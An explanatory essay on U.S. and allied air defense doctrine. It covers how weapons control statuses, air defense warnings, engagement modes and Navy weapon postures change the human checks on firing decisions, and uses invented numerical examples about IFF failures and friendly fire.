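# Weapons Hold, Tight and Free: How Commanders Change the Human Checks on Automated Air Defense

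## How an air defense unit decides to fire

Ground-based air defense units shoot down aircraft, drones and missiles before they reach what the units are protecting. The U.S. Army's *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022) lists American systems ranging from Patriot and THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense), which cover medium and high altitudes, to short-range systems such as Avenger. Each has sensors, launchers, computers and a crew, connected by radio and data links to a headquarters that may be far away.

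The crew works under terms that commanders set in advance and can change during a fight. The main account of those terms is the U.S. Army's air and missile defense field manual, *FM 3-01* (2020). Under the manual, Army officers command the batteries, but an area air defense commander controls their fire. This officer usually also commands the joint force's air component. Much of the vocabulary comes from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), which binds all the services. A new edition replaced it on 6 April 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*.

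A human check is a point in the firing sequence at which a person can stop a shot and has enough time and information to decide whether to. An operator who has a stop button but only one second to use it does not provide a check. Neither does a colonel who has minutes to decide but whose only evidence is the word "hostile" beside a symbol.

### One engagement, step by step

The full sequence for an air defense unit, such as a Patriot battery with a single aircraft flying toward it, has eight steps: detect, track, identify, decide, authorize, launch, guide and assess.

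When the radar receives an echo, people have already done their part in detection by choosing where to put the radar and whether it may transmit, and there is no shot to stop yet.

A radar echo becomes a track, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff define as a digital representation of an object, only after software or an operator has evaluated it. From then on, everyone up the chain looks at the track rather than the aircraft, and the track may stop matching the aircraft. A radar may stop separating two aircraft that fly close together, or lose an aircraft behind a mountain and then pick up an echo that nobody can match to the old track. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's 1993 report to Congress on fratricide, the shooting of one's own or allied forces by mistake, describes both problems. An operator who notices such an error can correct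 the track before anyone has considered firing.

Next, a person or a machine identifies the object as friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. Positive identification uses evidence about the object itself, such as its appearance, its radio emissions or its reply to a coded query. Procedural identification checks whether it keeps to the agreed routes, altitudes and times. An aircraft may count as hostile if it strays from them and nobody can identify it another way. A crew may also extend one aircraft's identity to others flying in formation with it, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe as "guilt by association".

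Patriot and the Navy's Aegis ships have a function that can identify aircraft automatically, without a person. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that it reduces work and speeds up identification when the sky is crowded, but risks friendly fire, attacks on civilians, or protecting an enemy by mistake. When the function is on, the software labels each aircraft, and a person can protect a mislabeled one only by noticing the error in time to challenge it.

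A unit may have reason not to fire on an aircraft labeled hostile. The aircraft may be out of range, or another weapon may be better placed. American doctrine includes an intermediate stage called commit authority, which is permission to prepare an engagement, for instance by ordering a battery to track and target the aircraft, but not to fire. Even where one unit holds both the power to prepare and the power to fire, the Joint Chiefs of Staff treat the decision to engage as "separate and unique", so a commander can let preparations continue while withholding permission to fire.

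The next step is approval. Under centralized control, the battery must ask a higher headquarters for permission to engage each track, and it cannot fire without approval except in self-defense. Under decentralized control, headquarters monitors the battery and intervenes only by exception. A person at headquarters can stop an engagement under either arrangement, but a dead radio or a distracted officer prevents the shot under centralized control and lets it go ahead under decentralized control. According to the U.S. Army, Patriot units typically wait for an order by voice or data link before engaging aircraft.

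At launch, the weapons control operator fires, or the system fires by itself if the crew has set it to automatic. A person can still order "cease fire", which stops the firing sequence against that target but lets missiles already in the air continue. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, a 2014 assessment by the Pentagon's operational test office, describes another safeguard in newer American identification equipment, a last coded query sent just before weapons release that even a transponder in standby can answer. At the time, the testers found that both Patriot and Aegis needed improvement before they could make full use of it.

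While the missile is in flight, only an emergency order to "hold fire" can save the aircraft. The U.S. Army requires units given this order to stop missiles already in flight from intercepting "if technically possible". Whether any check exists at this stage therefore depends on the missile's design.

Last, the crew assesses the result. Planners try to place batteries so that they can shoot, look and shoot again, which saves interceptors. When distance or speed leaves no time to look, the number of missiles in the first salvo must be set beforehand. Assessment can prevent a second shot, but it comes too late for an aircraft that the first has destroyed.

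The number of people in this chain varies. The U.S. Army divides the work of a fire control element, the team that runs the air battle, into five functions: fire control, surveillance, identification, weapons control and information control. One person may cover several of them when the pace allows, and in light to moderate combat the identification and fire control posts may merge. The same person then identifies the track and manages the decision to shoot it, which removes a second opinion without any change in the written rules.

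Every step matters because one good intervention is enough to stop a mistaken shot. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Avoiding Fratricide*, another chapter of the 1993 report, treats an attack as a chain that correct information can break at any link. It cites a computer simulation of land combat in which fratricide vanished if the forces had either perfect knowledge of where everyone was or perfect identification. Real checks are imperfect, though, and they are not independent, so counting the people in the chain overstates the protection. The battery and headquarters usually judge the same track with the same label, so an error at the identification step can get past three people who could each have stopped the shot.

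### Why a missing reply proves little

The best-known source of that label is identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. An antenna mounted with the radar sends the query toward the target. If the code is valid, a transponder on the aircraft broadcasts a reply, which the operator can see on the radar screen. In the Mark XII system that the Office of Technology Assessment described, the query is sent at 1.03 gigahertz and the reply at 1.09. The encrypted version, Mode 4, prevents an enemy from triggering the transponder to locate friendly aircraft. Mode 5 is its designated successor. BAE Systems (2025) announced a $30 million U.S. Navy contract to refresh the transponders.

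A valid reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, provided the enemy has not copied or guessed the code, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. A silent aircraft may be neutral, or it may be friendly but jammed or without a working transponder. A friendly aircraft with out-of-date codes would also stay silent, because a transponder does not respond to queries it cannot validate. The pilot may also have switched the transponder off. Experienced pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that they did this in Vietnam when entering enemy airspace, for fear that a query would reveal them.

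How much weight a missing reply should carry also depends on how many friendly and enemy aircraft are flying. In an invented example, 200 friendly and 10 enemy aircraft are in the area, 95 percent of the friendly aircraft reply, and no enemy does. Ten friendly and ten enemy aircraft are then silent, so a silent track is equally likely to be either. If there are instead 10 friendly and 200 enemy aircraft, and the equipment performs the same, a silent track is friendly about once in 400 cases. This is why the Office of Technology Assessment thought a missing reply would probably not justify firing in wars where the United States dominates the air.

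A unit needs to settle in advance how it will treat an ambiguous track, and the choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In the Office of Technology Assessment's account of wartime practice, Navy crews defending an aircraft carrier assume that an approaching aircraft is hostile unless it can prove itself friendly or at least nonthreatening, because a single attacker that gets through can cripple the ship. Forces defending a wide area in layers make the opposite assumption, since the next layer can catch whatever they let pass. The U.S. Army allows either approach. Its examples of grounds on which commanders may declare an aircraft hostile include "not providing an appropriate friendly identification code". This seems to conflict with the Office's statement that a lack of response is not positive evidence of an enemy. The two are compatible only if "hostile" means that the unit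 may treat the track as an enemy, not that it knows the track is one.

### Four settings on different steps

Commanders adjust this sequence through four kinds of setting. These control different things and apply at different points in the sequence, although in everyday talk people call them all "readiness".

| Setting | Question it answers | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons control status (hold, tight or free) | Which tracks may the unit fire on? | Between identify and decide |
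| Air defense warning (white, yellow or red), with the alert state that governs crews, equipment and radar emission | How likely is an attack, and how ready must the unit be? | Before detect |
| Engagement authority, with the mode of control | Who may approve the shot? | Authorize |
| Engagement mode (semi-automatic or automatic) | Does the system wait for a person before it fires? | Launch |

Changing one of these settings does not by definition change another. A red warning means that an attack is imminent or under way, but it does not change which tracks the battery may shoot. A setting also does not have to cover everything in the sky. The U.S. Army allows different warnings for aircraft and for missiles, different approving levels for ballistic missiles, drones, airplanes and helicopters, and a weapons control status that applies to one weapon, one block of airspace or one type of aircraft.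 A battery may therefore need permission from a much higher level of command to fire at one track while having the authority to fire at another on its own.

An air defense system's engagement mode is the setting that most directly determines whether a person acts before a launch, but it is not one of the six categories into which the Army sorts its air defense rules of engagement. Those categories include weapons control status, levels of control and modes of control. The manual's paragraphs on control mention automatic operation only in the definition of "engage hold", an order that keeps a Patriot or THAAD system from automatically engaging a particular target.

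### Coupling

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), a study of high-risk technologies, the sociologist Charles Perrow provided terms for describing what such switches might do to a force. His central term, coupling, refers to how little slack a process has. Perrow lists the features of tight coupling in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory. The process cannot wait, its steps come in a fixed order, and only one method reaches the goal. There is little to spare in supplies, equipment or personnel. Any buffers and backups have been designed in beforehand, whereas people in a loosely coupled system can often improvise with what is at hand.

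Interactive complexity is the potential for parts of a system to affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. A system can have this property without tight coupling, as a university does, or tight coupling alone, as a dam does.

Perrow classes weapon systems as both complex and tightly coupled, and an engagement against a ballistic missile fits his description of tight coupling well. The missile's flight time limits how long the crew has to act, the steps must follow a fixed order, and there are few interceptors. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want responses to ballistic missiles planned and rehearsed in advance because of "compressed timelines". With a lone aircraft at long range, the crew has time to query it again, ask headquarters, or wait for it to turn.

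Coupling depends on more than hardware, which is the part of the theory that is useful for air defense. Perrow's own example is air traffic control, which became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were feasible. If a rule can add slack to a system, a commander's order might remove it. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, think Perrow is too pessimistic because the only engineering remedy he considers is redundancy. They name others, including decoupling and interlocks, which are devices that block an action until some condition holds. A launcher that will not fire until a person approves is an interlock in this sense. They define coupling slightly differently, emphasizing the number of tight links between parts where Perrow emphasizes slack. Slack is the more useful measure for a firing sequence because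 a check takes time.

When a commander moves one of these switches toward readiness, whether the force becomes more tightly coupled may depend on the switch. A system that no longer waits for approval has lost slack. Widening the choice of permitted targets, however, may leave every pause in place and change only which mistakes are likely. Approval at a lower level may move a check to another person without removing it. An early warning might even add slack, because the crew would be awake and the radar on before the first echo.

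The effect of the settings is hard to isolate because the threat shortens the available time whatever the settings are. According to the U.S. Army, Avenger crews and the gunners who defend bases against rockets and mortars hold authority to fire at the lowest level because their engagements cannot wait for approval to travel through the chain of command. These crews had no spare time even before anyone changed a setting. A fair test has to hold the threat constant and identify which pause each setting removes and who was using it.

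## Weapons hold, tight and free

Weapons control status determines which tracks a unit may fire on. The U.S. Army takes its definitions of the three statuses from the joint manual, so the same wording applies to a Patriot battery, a Navy ship and a fighter pilot.

| Status | Rank | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Most restrictive | "Units may only fire in self-defense or when ordered by proper higher authority" |
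| Weapons tight | Normal | Units may fire only on targets "identified as hostile in accordance with current ROE" |
| Weapons free | Least restrictive | Units may engage "any target not positively identified as friendly in accordance with current ROE" |

ROE are the rules of engagement, the directives that tell forces when, against whom and on whose authority they may use force.

Under weapons tight, a unit may fire only at tracks it has grounds to call hostile, so unidentified tracks are off limits. Under weapons free, it may fire at any track that hasn't been positively identified as friendly. Moving from tight to free therefore adds every unidentified track to the permitted targets, even though the crew has learned nothing new about any of them. Under weapons hold, a unit may fire only in self-defense or on orders from higher up, even if a track has been firmly identified as hostile.

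All three statuses are permissions, so a crew under weapons free may still query an aircraft again or let it pass. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want forces to use any available time to resolve doubtful identities before firing, but weapons free itself no longer requires the crew to wait for an answer.

Taken literally, weapons free lets crews fire on more than unknown tracks. An airliner that a crew has correctly labeled neutral is also "not positively identified as friendly". The U.S. Army clearly does not want that airliner shot down, since it lists sparing neutral tracks among the main uses of "hold fire", the emergency order to stop a shot. The Army's 2022 short-range manual reprints the definition of weapons free with "and law of armed conflict" added in square brackets after the reference to the rules of engagement. That law forbids attacks on civilians, so the added words rule out firing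 on an airliner that the crew has recognized, but they give less protection to one still labeled "unknown".

The word "hold" could cause errors because it also appears in "hold fire" and "engage hold", which apply to particular engagements and do not change what a unit may shoot at in general.

### How a track becomes hostile or friendly

A status has no effect until somebody labels the tracks. The Army normally prefers positive identification, which relies on the target's own characteristics, to procedural identification, which relies on its route, height and timing. Positive evidence includes appearance, emissions, IFF replies and non-cooperative target recognition, which identifies the type of aircraft without the aircraft's help. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also count a radar contact that matches a position report over an authenticated radio channel, and an aircraft's point of origin, though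 origin is only indirect evidence of who is flying it.

Procedural identification can misidentify aircraft. Suppose returning friendly aircraft must fly down a certain corridor at 3,000 meters between 06:00 and 06:30. A track in the corridor at 06:15 counts as friendly, even though nobody has identified the aircraft itself, while one there at 06:45 may count as hostile. An enemy who discovers the corridor can therefore pass as friendly, and a friendly pilot who is late or lost may be treated as hostile. Forces generally combine the two methods, so that an aircraft with a broken transponder can still be identified by its route.

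The definitions give the two kinds of evidence different weight. Under weapons free, crews may fire on any track not "positively" identified as friendly. Under weapons tight, a target must be "identified as hostile", but the definition doesn't require that identification to be positive. On a strict reading, a pilot with a dead transponder who flies the corridor perfectly is a permitted target under free, because the only evidence that the pilot is friendly is procedural. Under tight, a pilot who strays from the corridor can become a target on procedural evidence alone. Both definitions refer to the current rules of engagement, so commanders can use those rules to correct either result, but crews then need to know the rules as well as the one-word status.

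Hostile criteria are the conditions under which a unit may declare something hostile. The U.S. Army's examples for an airplane or helicopter include lacking a friendly code, starting to attack, and appearing to be in an attack posture. A drone may be declared hostile for watching a friendly force. Ballistic missiles and large rockets generally count as hostile from the start, because few other things fly as they do. These criteria differ greatly in strength. A missing code does not establish that an aircraft is hostile the way dropping bombs on a friendly base does.

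The protection that tight offers therefore depends on the criteria for calling a track hostile, which are set outside the definition. If a commander accepts a missing code as sufficient by itself, every silent track counts as hostile, and a unit under tight may shoot at nearly everything it could shoot at under free. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow the meaning of "hostile" to change during a campaign, and commanders publish the changes through special instructions and amendments to the rules of engagement. A force can become much more permissive this way while its announced status remains "tight".

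The highest headquarters able to manage the battle normally keeps the authority to apply these criteria and identify tracks, but short-range units normally receive both that authority and the authority to engage. Under weapons tight, a short-range crew may therefore fire on a track that it labeled "hostile" itself. For larger units, the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that differences in data links and displays may prevent them from all seeing the same identification information, and suggest using fewer kinds of label to reduce confusion. Otherwise, if two batteries are under weapons tight, one could see an aircraft as hostile while the other sees it as unknown, and only the first would have permission to fire.

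### Where the wording comes from

The vocabulary is older than the current manuals, and American forces share it with their allies. The Department of Defense's 1987 dictionary of military terms already included NATO glossary terms under a standardization agreement, STANAG 3680.

NATO's glossary, AAP-06, defines the three statuses in nearly the same way as the American definitions, but uses "recognized" instead of "identified". Its version of hold allows fire in self-defense or in response to a formal order, while the American version requires the order to come from "proper higher authority". The NATO definitions also leave out the rules of engagement. NATO forces have such rules too, but the American wording makes explicit that the meaning of tight and free can change with them.

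The American services negotiate the wording of joint doctrine. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine for Countering Air and Missile Threats* (1999) took seven years to complete. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Airpower Gains in the Doctrine Wars*, the final arguments were over phrases and even single words that had become too closely associated with one service for the others to accept.

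The Navy must follow the joint definitions. For spoken orders, crews use short code words on the radio. *Brevity* (2025), published by ALSSA, which writes procedures for all the services, standardizes those code words across the American forces, including the Navy. It omits codes that belong to a single service and differs from NATO's list, APP-7. A multinational force therefore has to check that its members mean the same thing by the same word. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want partners to standardize, document and if possible rehearse their terms before anyone has to decide whether to shoot.

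The Army's text may have changed since 2020. A bookseller lists a paperback of FM 3-01 dated August 2025, which could be a new edition or a reprint (U.S. Army, 2025).

### What the step from tight to free costs

An example with invented numbers shows what a commander gains and loses by changing the status. A force is tracking 1,000 friendly and 100 enemy aircraft, which its crews have labeled as follows.

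| Aircraft | Labeled friendly | Unknown | Labeled hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 friendly | 978 | 20 | 2 |
| 100 enemy | 0 | 40 | 60 |

The 20 unknown friendly aircraft gave no IFF reply, and nothing else has identified them. The crews have wrongly labeled two other friendly aircraft hostile. If the units shoot at everything they are allowed to, they engage 60 enemy and 2 friendly aircraft under weapons tight, and 100 enemy and 22 friendly aircraft under weapons free.

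Under tight, about 97 percent of the targets are enemies, and under free about 82 percent. The change should be judged by the targets it adds, not by the overall percentage, because the 62 aircraft labeled hostile were targets already. Moving to free adds 60 more, of which 40 are enemies and 20 are friends, so each additional shot has a one-in-three chance of being aimed at a friend.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how harmful it is to let an enemy through compared with shooting at a friend. The break-even point is the number of unknown friends divided by the number of unknown enemies, here 20 divided by 40, or 0.5. Free is the better choice if one enemy getting through is more than half as bad as engaging one friendly aircraft. The result changes quickly with how often friendly aircraft fail to reply.

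| IFF failure rate | Friends engaged under free | Enemy share of the added targets | Free is better if one enemy getting through is worse than engaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7 | 89% | 0.125 friends |
| 2% | 22 | 67% | 0.5 friends |
| 4% | 42 | 50% | 1 friend |
| 10% | 102 | 29% | 2.5 friends |
| 20% | 202 | 17% | 5 friends |

Tight produces the same result in every row, 60 enemies and 2 friends, because a silent friend stays unknown and is therefore safe. If losing a friend and letting an enemy through do equal harm, free is the better choice only while the failure rate is below 4 percent. At 10 percent, free is better only if an enemy that gets through does more than two and a half times the harm of losing a friend. A cruise missile that might carry a nuclear warhead would meet that condition, but a single enemy aircraft headed for an empty airfield probably would not.

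The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the same tradeoff without numbers. In their example, many aircraft and cruise missiles attack at once, possibly carrying weapons of mass destruction. A commander may then have to accept weaker identification and a greater risk of friendly fire to reduce the chance that an attacker gets through, and the Joint Chiefs leave that decision to the commander.

The table assumes that the force has enough missiles. Suppose it has only 100, uses one per target, and faces the 10 percent failure rate. Free then permits 202 targets. If the crews shoot at targets in the order they appear, they will engage about 50 enemies and 50 friends, which is fewer enemies and more friends than under tight. If they start with the tracks labeled hostile and spend the remaining 38 missiles on unknown ones, they will engage about 71 enemies and 29 friends. The order in which crews engage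 targets can matter as much as the status, and none of the three definitions covers it.

An average failure rate can also mislead, because failures come in groups. If a squadron takes off with yesterday's codes, all its aircraft will fail to identify themselves at once, probably in the same area. A battery facing that squadron would see a failure rate far above a force-wide average of 2 percent.

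A commander can also improve the exchange without changing the status. If better sensors identified 30 of the 40 unknown enemies, the defense would engage 90 enemies under tight and still only 2 friends. Switching to free would then add only 10 enemies and the same 20 friends, raising the break-even point from 0.5 to 2. Much of free's apparent advantage comes from poor identification. Keeping friendly aircraft out of the area would lower the break-even point. With 100 friendly aircraft instead of 1,000, and a 10 percent failure rate, only 10 would be silent, and the break-even point would fall to 0.25.

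### Self-defense under weapons hold

In the example, a force under hold would not engage anyone on its own initiative unless one of its units believed it was under attack. Self-defense is an exception to every status. The U.S. Army calls it a right but describes it as a duty, since commanders at every level must take "whatever action is necessary to protect their forces and equipment" from air or missile attack. A higher commander's order to hold does not suspend that duty.

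For tight and free, the Joint Chiefs of Staff add that a unit may normally engage any missile that directly threatens it, "friend or foe". The rule makes sense because a stray friendly missile is as deadly to the crew as an enemy one. But it also removes identity, the basis of the difference between tight and free, from the decision. If the radar or its software misclassifies an airplane as an incoming missile, the crew may believe it can fire whatever the airplane's IFF status. This danger exists under tight as well as free. In 2003, a Patriot unit under weapons tight shot down a British Tornado.

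The self-defense exception weakens hold because it returns the decision to the crew, and hold was meant to take it away from them. A higher headquarters normally has more radars, more radio links and a better idea of where friendly aircraft are. In self-defense the crew decides alone, quickly, and when it is most frightened. It also has to judge intentions, because the joint definition of self-defense covers threats of attack as well as attacks. A friendly aircraft diving toward the battery on its way home can look very much like a threat. If three of the 20 silent friends in the example did this, hold might not save them.

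The size of the self-defense exception depends on whom a unit may defend. According to the U.S. Air Force, self-defense "may or may not extend to defense of others", and special instructions normally specify whether it does. This matters more to an air defense battery than to most troops, because the battery exists mainly to protect other people. If self-defense covers only the battery, a crew under hold must wait for an order while a bomber flies past it toward a city. If it also covers the city, the crew may shoot at anything that appears to be attacking the city. The Army lists attacking an asset as an example of hostile behavior, so hold would then allow many of the same shots as tight. It would still rule out shooting at a track that was suspect only because of a missing code or a wrong turn.

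Commanders can set limits through the area air defense plan, from which units take their statuses and identification criteria. The U.S. Army lists self-defense criteria among the plan's contents. A plan could, for example, specify which speeds, headings and distances a crew should treat as an attack. Such criteria would leave less to the crew's judgment, although no list can anticipate every approach a friendly pilot might make.

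### Who declares a status, and for what

The area air defense commander sets the weapons control status and may delegate that power to subordinate commanders. Each declaration applies to a particular area and time, and the commander can set different statuses for different weapon systems, volumes of airspace and types of aircraft. The rules cover fighters as well as missile batteries. The Joint Chiefs of Staff explicitly include small arms, so the rules also apply to an infantry squad firing rifles at a drone.

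Several statuses can therefore be in force at once. In a hypothetical case, a commander might order Patriot batteries to weapons hold for airplanes and weapons free for ballistic missiles. Avenger crews in the northern sector might be at weapons free for drones below 300 meters from 02:00 to 04:00, and at weapons tight for everything else. Saying that "the force is at weapons tight" would then be wrong or incomplete. The status also doesn't change whose approval is needed to fire, so a Patriot battery under centralized control still needs permission even at weapons free.

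The Joint Chiefs of Staff name ballistic missiles as a class that may need its own weapons control status. The choice between tight and free matters less for these missiles than for aircraft. The Army bases the rules of engagement for ballistic missiles on their trajectory, which no airliner or friendly fighter follows. Few such tracks should remain unknown, so free should permit few targets that tight does not.

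Geography can have a similar effect. Commanders may establish weapons free zones around key government infrastructure while the surrounding areas remain at tight or hold. The arithmetic of the 1,100 tracks suggests that this is justified where an attacker that gets through would do great harm and few friendly aircraft have any reason to fly. To meet the second condition, someone must keep friendly pilots out of the zone and make sure they know when it is active, because a pilot who enters by mistake with a failed transponder loses the protection that weapons tight would have given.

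### A looser status for drones

American doctrine lets a commander set a separate status for a type of air platform, such as drones, but it does not prescribe a looser status for them. It loosens the treatment of drones instead through broader hostile criteria, which a drone may meet merely by watching a friendly force. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also delegate authority to fire on drones to the lowest-level short-range units, while authority to fire on enemy aircraft normally stays with a sector commander or higher.

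The services appear to be applying their existing vocabulary to drones. ALSSA (2023) covers counter-drone missions in the same procedures as ballistic missile defense and aircraft identification. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New JIATF 401 Handbook Reframes Counter-Drone Defense Around Five First Principles*, a 2026 American handbook on drone defense takes its glossary from existing joint publications, including those on air defense and rules of engagement. Practice may vary more between bases inside the United States, because the Department of Defense's *Fact Sheet C UAS Policy in the US Homeland* gives commanders there 60 days to issue counter-drone procedures for their own installations.

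The case for weapons free is often stronger against small drones than against airplanes, even though small drones are harder to identify. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that identifying small enemy drones is hard partly because they resemble small friendly ones. In another invented example, a force flies 50 small drones without transponders and faces 50 enemy drones, of which its crews have identified 10. Free would make targets of the other 40 enemy drones and all 50 friendly ones, so the break-even point would be 1.25. That would be high for crewed aircraft, but a commander could reasonably accept it here because each mistake destroys a machine, while an enemy drone that gets through may kill people or direct artillery onto them.

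That argument holds only if everything the crews treat as a drone is one. When a status applies to one type of aircraft, the crew must identify the type correctly before deciding whether the aircraft is friend or enemy. The U.S. Army classes drones by weight, altitude and speed, and its three smallest groups normally fly below 18,000 feet and slower than 250 knots, as do helicopters and light airplanes. If a crew or its software sorts tracks mainly by height and speed, it could apply a weapons free order meant only for drones to a friendly helicopter whose transponder isn't transmitting.

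## Air defense warnings and alert states

A crew that sorts tracks by height and speed also relies on what headquarters has told it to expect. Commanders issue this expectation as an air defense warning, a color that applies to the whole force or to one region. The U.S. Army uses three colors.

| Warning | Attack by hostile aircraft or missiles is |
|---|---|
| White | Improbable |
| Yellow | Probable |
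| Red | Imminent or in progress |

The area air defense commander chooses a baseline color during planning. Later changes travel through command channels to the batteries and to the forces and sites they defend. The command team aboard a radar plane can recommend a change, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations*.

An older training text, the U.S. Army's *Establish Air Attack Warning System*, defines the colors by what a radar operator can observe. Yellow means "hostile or unknown" aircraft are heading toward the area, and red means hostile aircraft are inside it, or close by and likely to enter. Warnings can go straight from white to red. Because unknown aircraft are enough, a few friendly planes with dead transponders could trigger a yellow warning.

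An air defense warning is a forecast, not permission to fire, and the U.S. Army does not include warnings in its six categories of rules of engagement.

An alert state is an order that prescribes how many of a unit's people must be at their posts, how its equipment must be configured and whether its radar transmits. The senior air defense artillery commander sets it in coordination with the area and regional air defense commanders. Lower states leave time for maintenance and training. A higher state can strengthen the human checks by putting enough people on duty to keep identification and fire control separate, but it can also exhaust the crew if it lasts for days.

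### A warning that subordinates can only raise

Subordinate air defense commanders may issue a higher warning than headquarters for their own region or sector, but not a lower one. The Army's older text gave this power to any commander, for his own command. People in a sector may detect low-flying missiles before headquarters does, and they should not have to wait for permission to take cover. A mistaken red warning interrupts sleep and maintenance, which is less serious than the deaths a mistaken white could cause.

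Under this rule, the more sectors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will wrongly declare red. In an invented example, headquarters has declared yellow for 20 sectors, and each has an independent 2 percent chance per hour of wrongly going to red. The chance that at least one does so in a given hour is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent. With 100 sectors, it is about 87 percent. Sectors with good evidence that the sky is empty cannot offset the mistake by declaring white.

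Each commander wrongly goes to red on his own evidence in one hour out of 50, so if the 20 sectors act independently, an average of 0.4 of them are wrongly at red in any given hour. The error spreads if commanders treat a neighbor's red as a reason to go to red themselves. If every sector followed the first one to red, the entire force would be wrongly at red in a third of all hours.

Several red warnings can also look like confirmation when they all repeat one error. The chance that three particular sectors independently make this mistake in the same hour is 8 in a million. If all three are reacting to a single false track on a shared data link, the chance of three false reds is the chance of that one false track, which might be 2 in 100. Headquarters can tell whether the warnings are independent only by asking what each sector saw and whose radar saw it.

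### Whether red loosens the rules for firing

In American doctrine, a red warning does not automatically loosen the weapons control status, so an area air defense commander who wants both red and weapons free has to declare both. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025) lists warnings, weapons control status and fire control orders as three tools, and commanders may delegate the authority for each.

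In practice, the warning and the weapons control status are likely to move together, because the same commander controls both and the intelligence that justifies red also supports weapons free. A standing order could make the link automatic. The Army's older text describes local air defense warnings, which cover a specific part of the battlefield and, unlike the general colors, require specific reactions that commanders write into their units' procedures. If a commander with authority over the status wrote "red means weapons free" into those procedures, any subordinate able to raise the warning could also widen the range of permitted targets. The one-way rule, which is sensible for a forecast, would then apply to permission to fire.

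The U.S. Navy tried to keep weapon readiness separate from warnings. In 1992 the aircraft carrier USS Saratoga mistakenly fired two missiles into a Turkish destroyer during an exercise, killing five sailors. According to the Navy's *Weapon Systems Postures Purpose*, a training slide from the 1990s, that incident prompted a scale of "weapon postures" meant to prevent accidental firings. Companion slides, *Weapon Posture 3*, *Weapon Posture 2* and *Weapon Posture 1*, define the scale mainly by where the firing devices are. These are the mechanical or electrical parts a weapon needs in order to fire.

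| Posture | Firing devices | Time to become ready | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (most restrictive) | Removed and in the captain's custody | Several hours | Home port and nearby waters |
| 2 | In the custody of authorized crew, not installed | Several minutes | Routine deployment |
| 1 | Installed | Minimal action by the crew on watch | Exercise firings, or on a commander's order |

In posture 1 the captain may let the fire control system track and engage automatically, but no weapon will fire until the crew switches the system to a more warlike mode. The U.S. Navy's *Ship Systems Configuration* adds that mode to the scale as a fourth setting, "tactical".

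Postures 3 and 2 provide a stronger check than a rule does. If the firing device is in the captain's safe, a mistaken operator cannot launch, however convincing the track looks. The fleet still had more than 15 major weapons accidents or incidents after the postures took effect, but without the earlier rate it is impossible to tell whether they helped.

The U.S. Navy's *Weapon System Postures* states that one purpose of the scale is to let commanders set weapons "independent of readiness conditions or force threat warnings". According to the instructor's notes, however, heightened alert "will probably lead to transitions out of weapons postures", and some ships' battle orders still tied weapon settings to the threat warning.

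By custom, captains also had a one-way rule that let them raise readiness themselves. A posture does not limit the right of self-defense, but it may leave the ship unable to defend itself in time. Under the U.S. Navy's *Weapon Postures & ROE*, a captain is therefore expected to raise readiness when the ship needs protection and to keep the immediate superior informed. According to the U.S. Navy's *Transition Between Weapon Postures*, no superior had ever overruled a captain who did so in a threatening environment. The captains may always have been right, or superiors may not have wanted to answer for a ship hit after being ordered to stand down.

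### How a warning changes what crews shoot

Even if every other setting stays the same, a warning can change which aircraft a crew fires on, because it changes what the crew expects to see. In another invented example, a crew sees a fast track heading straight for the city it defends. Eighty percent of enemy aircraft and 4 percent of friendly ones behave this way at some point, so an enemy aircraft is 20 times as likely as a friendly one to do so.

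As with a missing IFF reply, the probability that a track with this cue is an enemy depends on how common enemies are. If one track in 1,000 is an enemy, the cue raises the odds from 1:999 to 20:999, a probability of 20/1,019, or about 2 percent. If one track in 10 is an enemy, the cue raises the odds from 1:9 to 20:9, a probability of 20/29, or about 69 percent. A second cue of the same strength multiplies the odds by 20 again if it is independent of the first.

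| Chance of an enemy before any cue | After one cue | After two independent cues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 29% |
| 1 in 100 | 17% | 80% |
| 1 in 10 | 69% | 98% |

A crew that believes it is in the bottom row may reasonably call the track hostile after one cue, but in the top row even two cues should not be enough. If crews label a track hostile once they think it more likely than not to be an enemy, one cue is enough whenever their initial estimate is above 1 in 21. Under weapons tight, that label permits the crew to fire. A warning that raises the crew's estimate past 1 in 21 can therefore lead to a launch that nobody would have made an hour earlier, even though the track, the weapons status and the rules have not changed.

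This reasoning is sound when the warning is correct, and a crew that ignored a real attack would be failing at its job. But if the warning is false or out of date, the crew thinks a track showing the cue is 69 percent likely to be an enemy, when about 98 of every 100 such tracks are friendly. A red warning reportedly preceded the cruiser USS Gettysburg's mistaken shootdown of an American fighter in 2024, though it did not necessarily cause the shootdown.

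Crews can also apply a sound warning to the wrong track. A red warning covers a whole region, but the danger is rarely spread evenly across it. If headquarters expects cruise missiles from the west, crews should be more suspicious of a track coming from that direction, but hardly any more suspicious of one climbing away from a civilian airport to the east.

### Flight 752

An Iranian air defense crew mistakenly shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 on 8 January 2020, minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. The two main official accounts are the Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020) and the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021).

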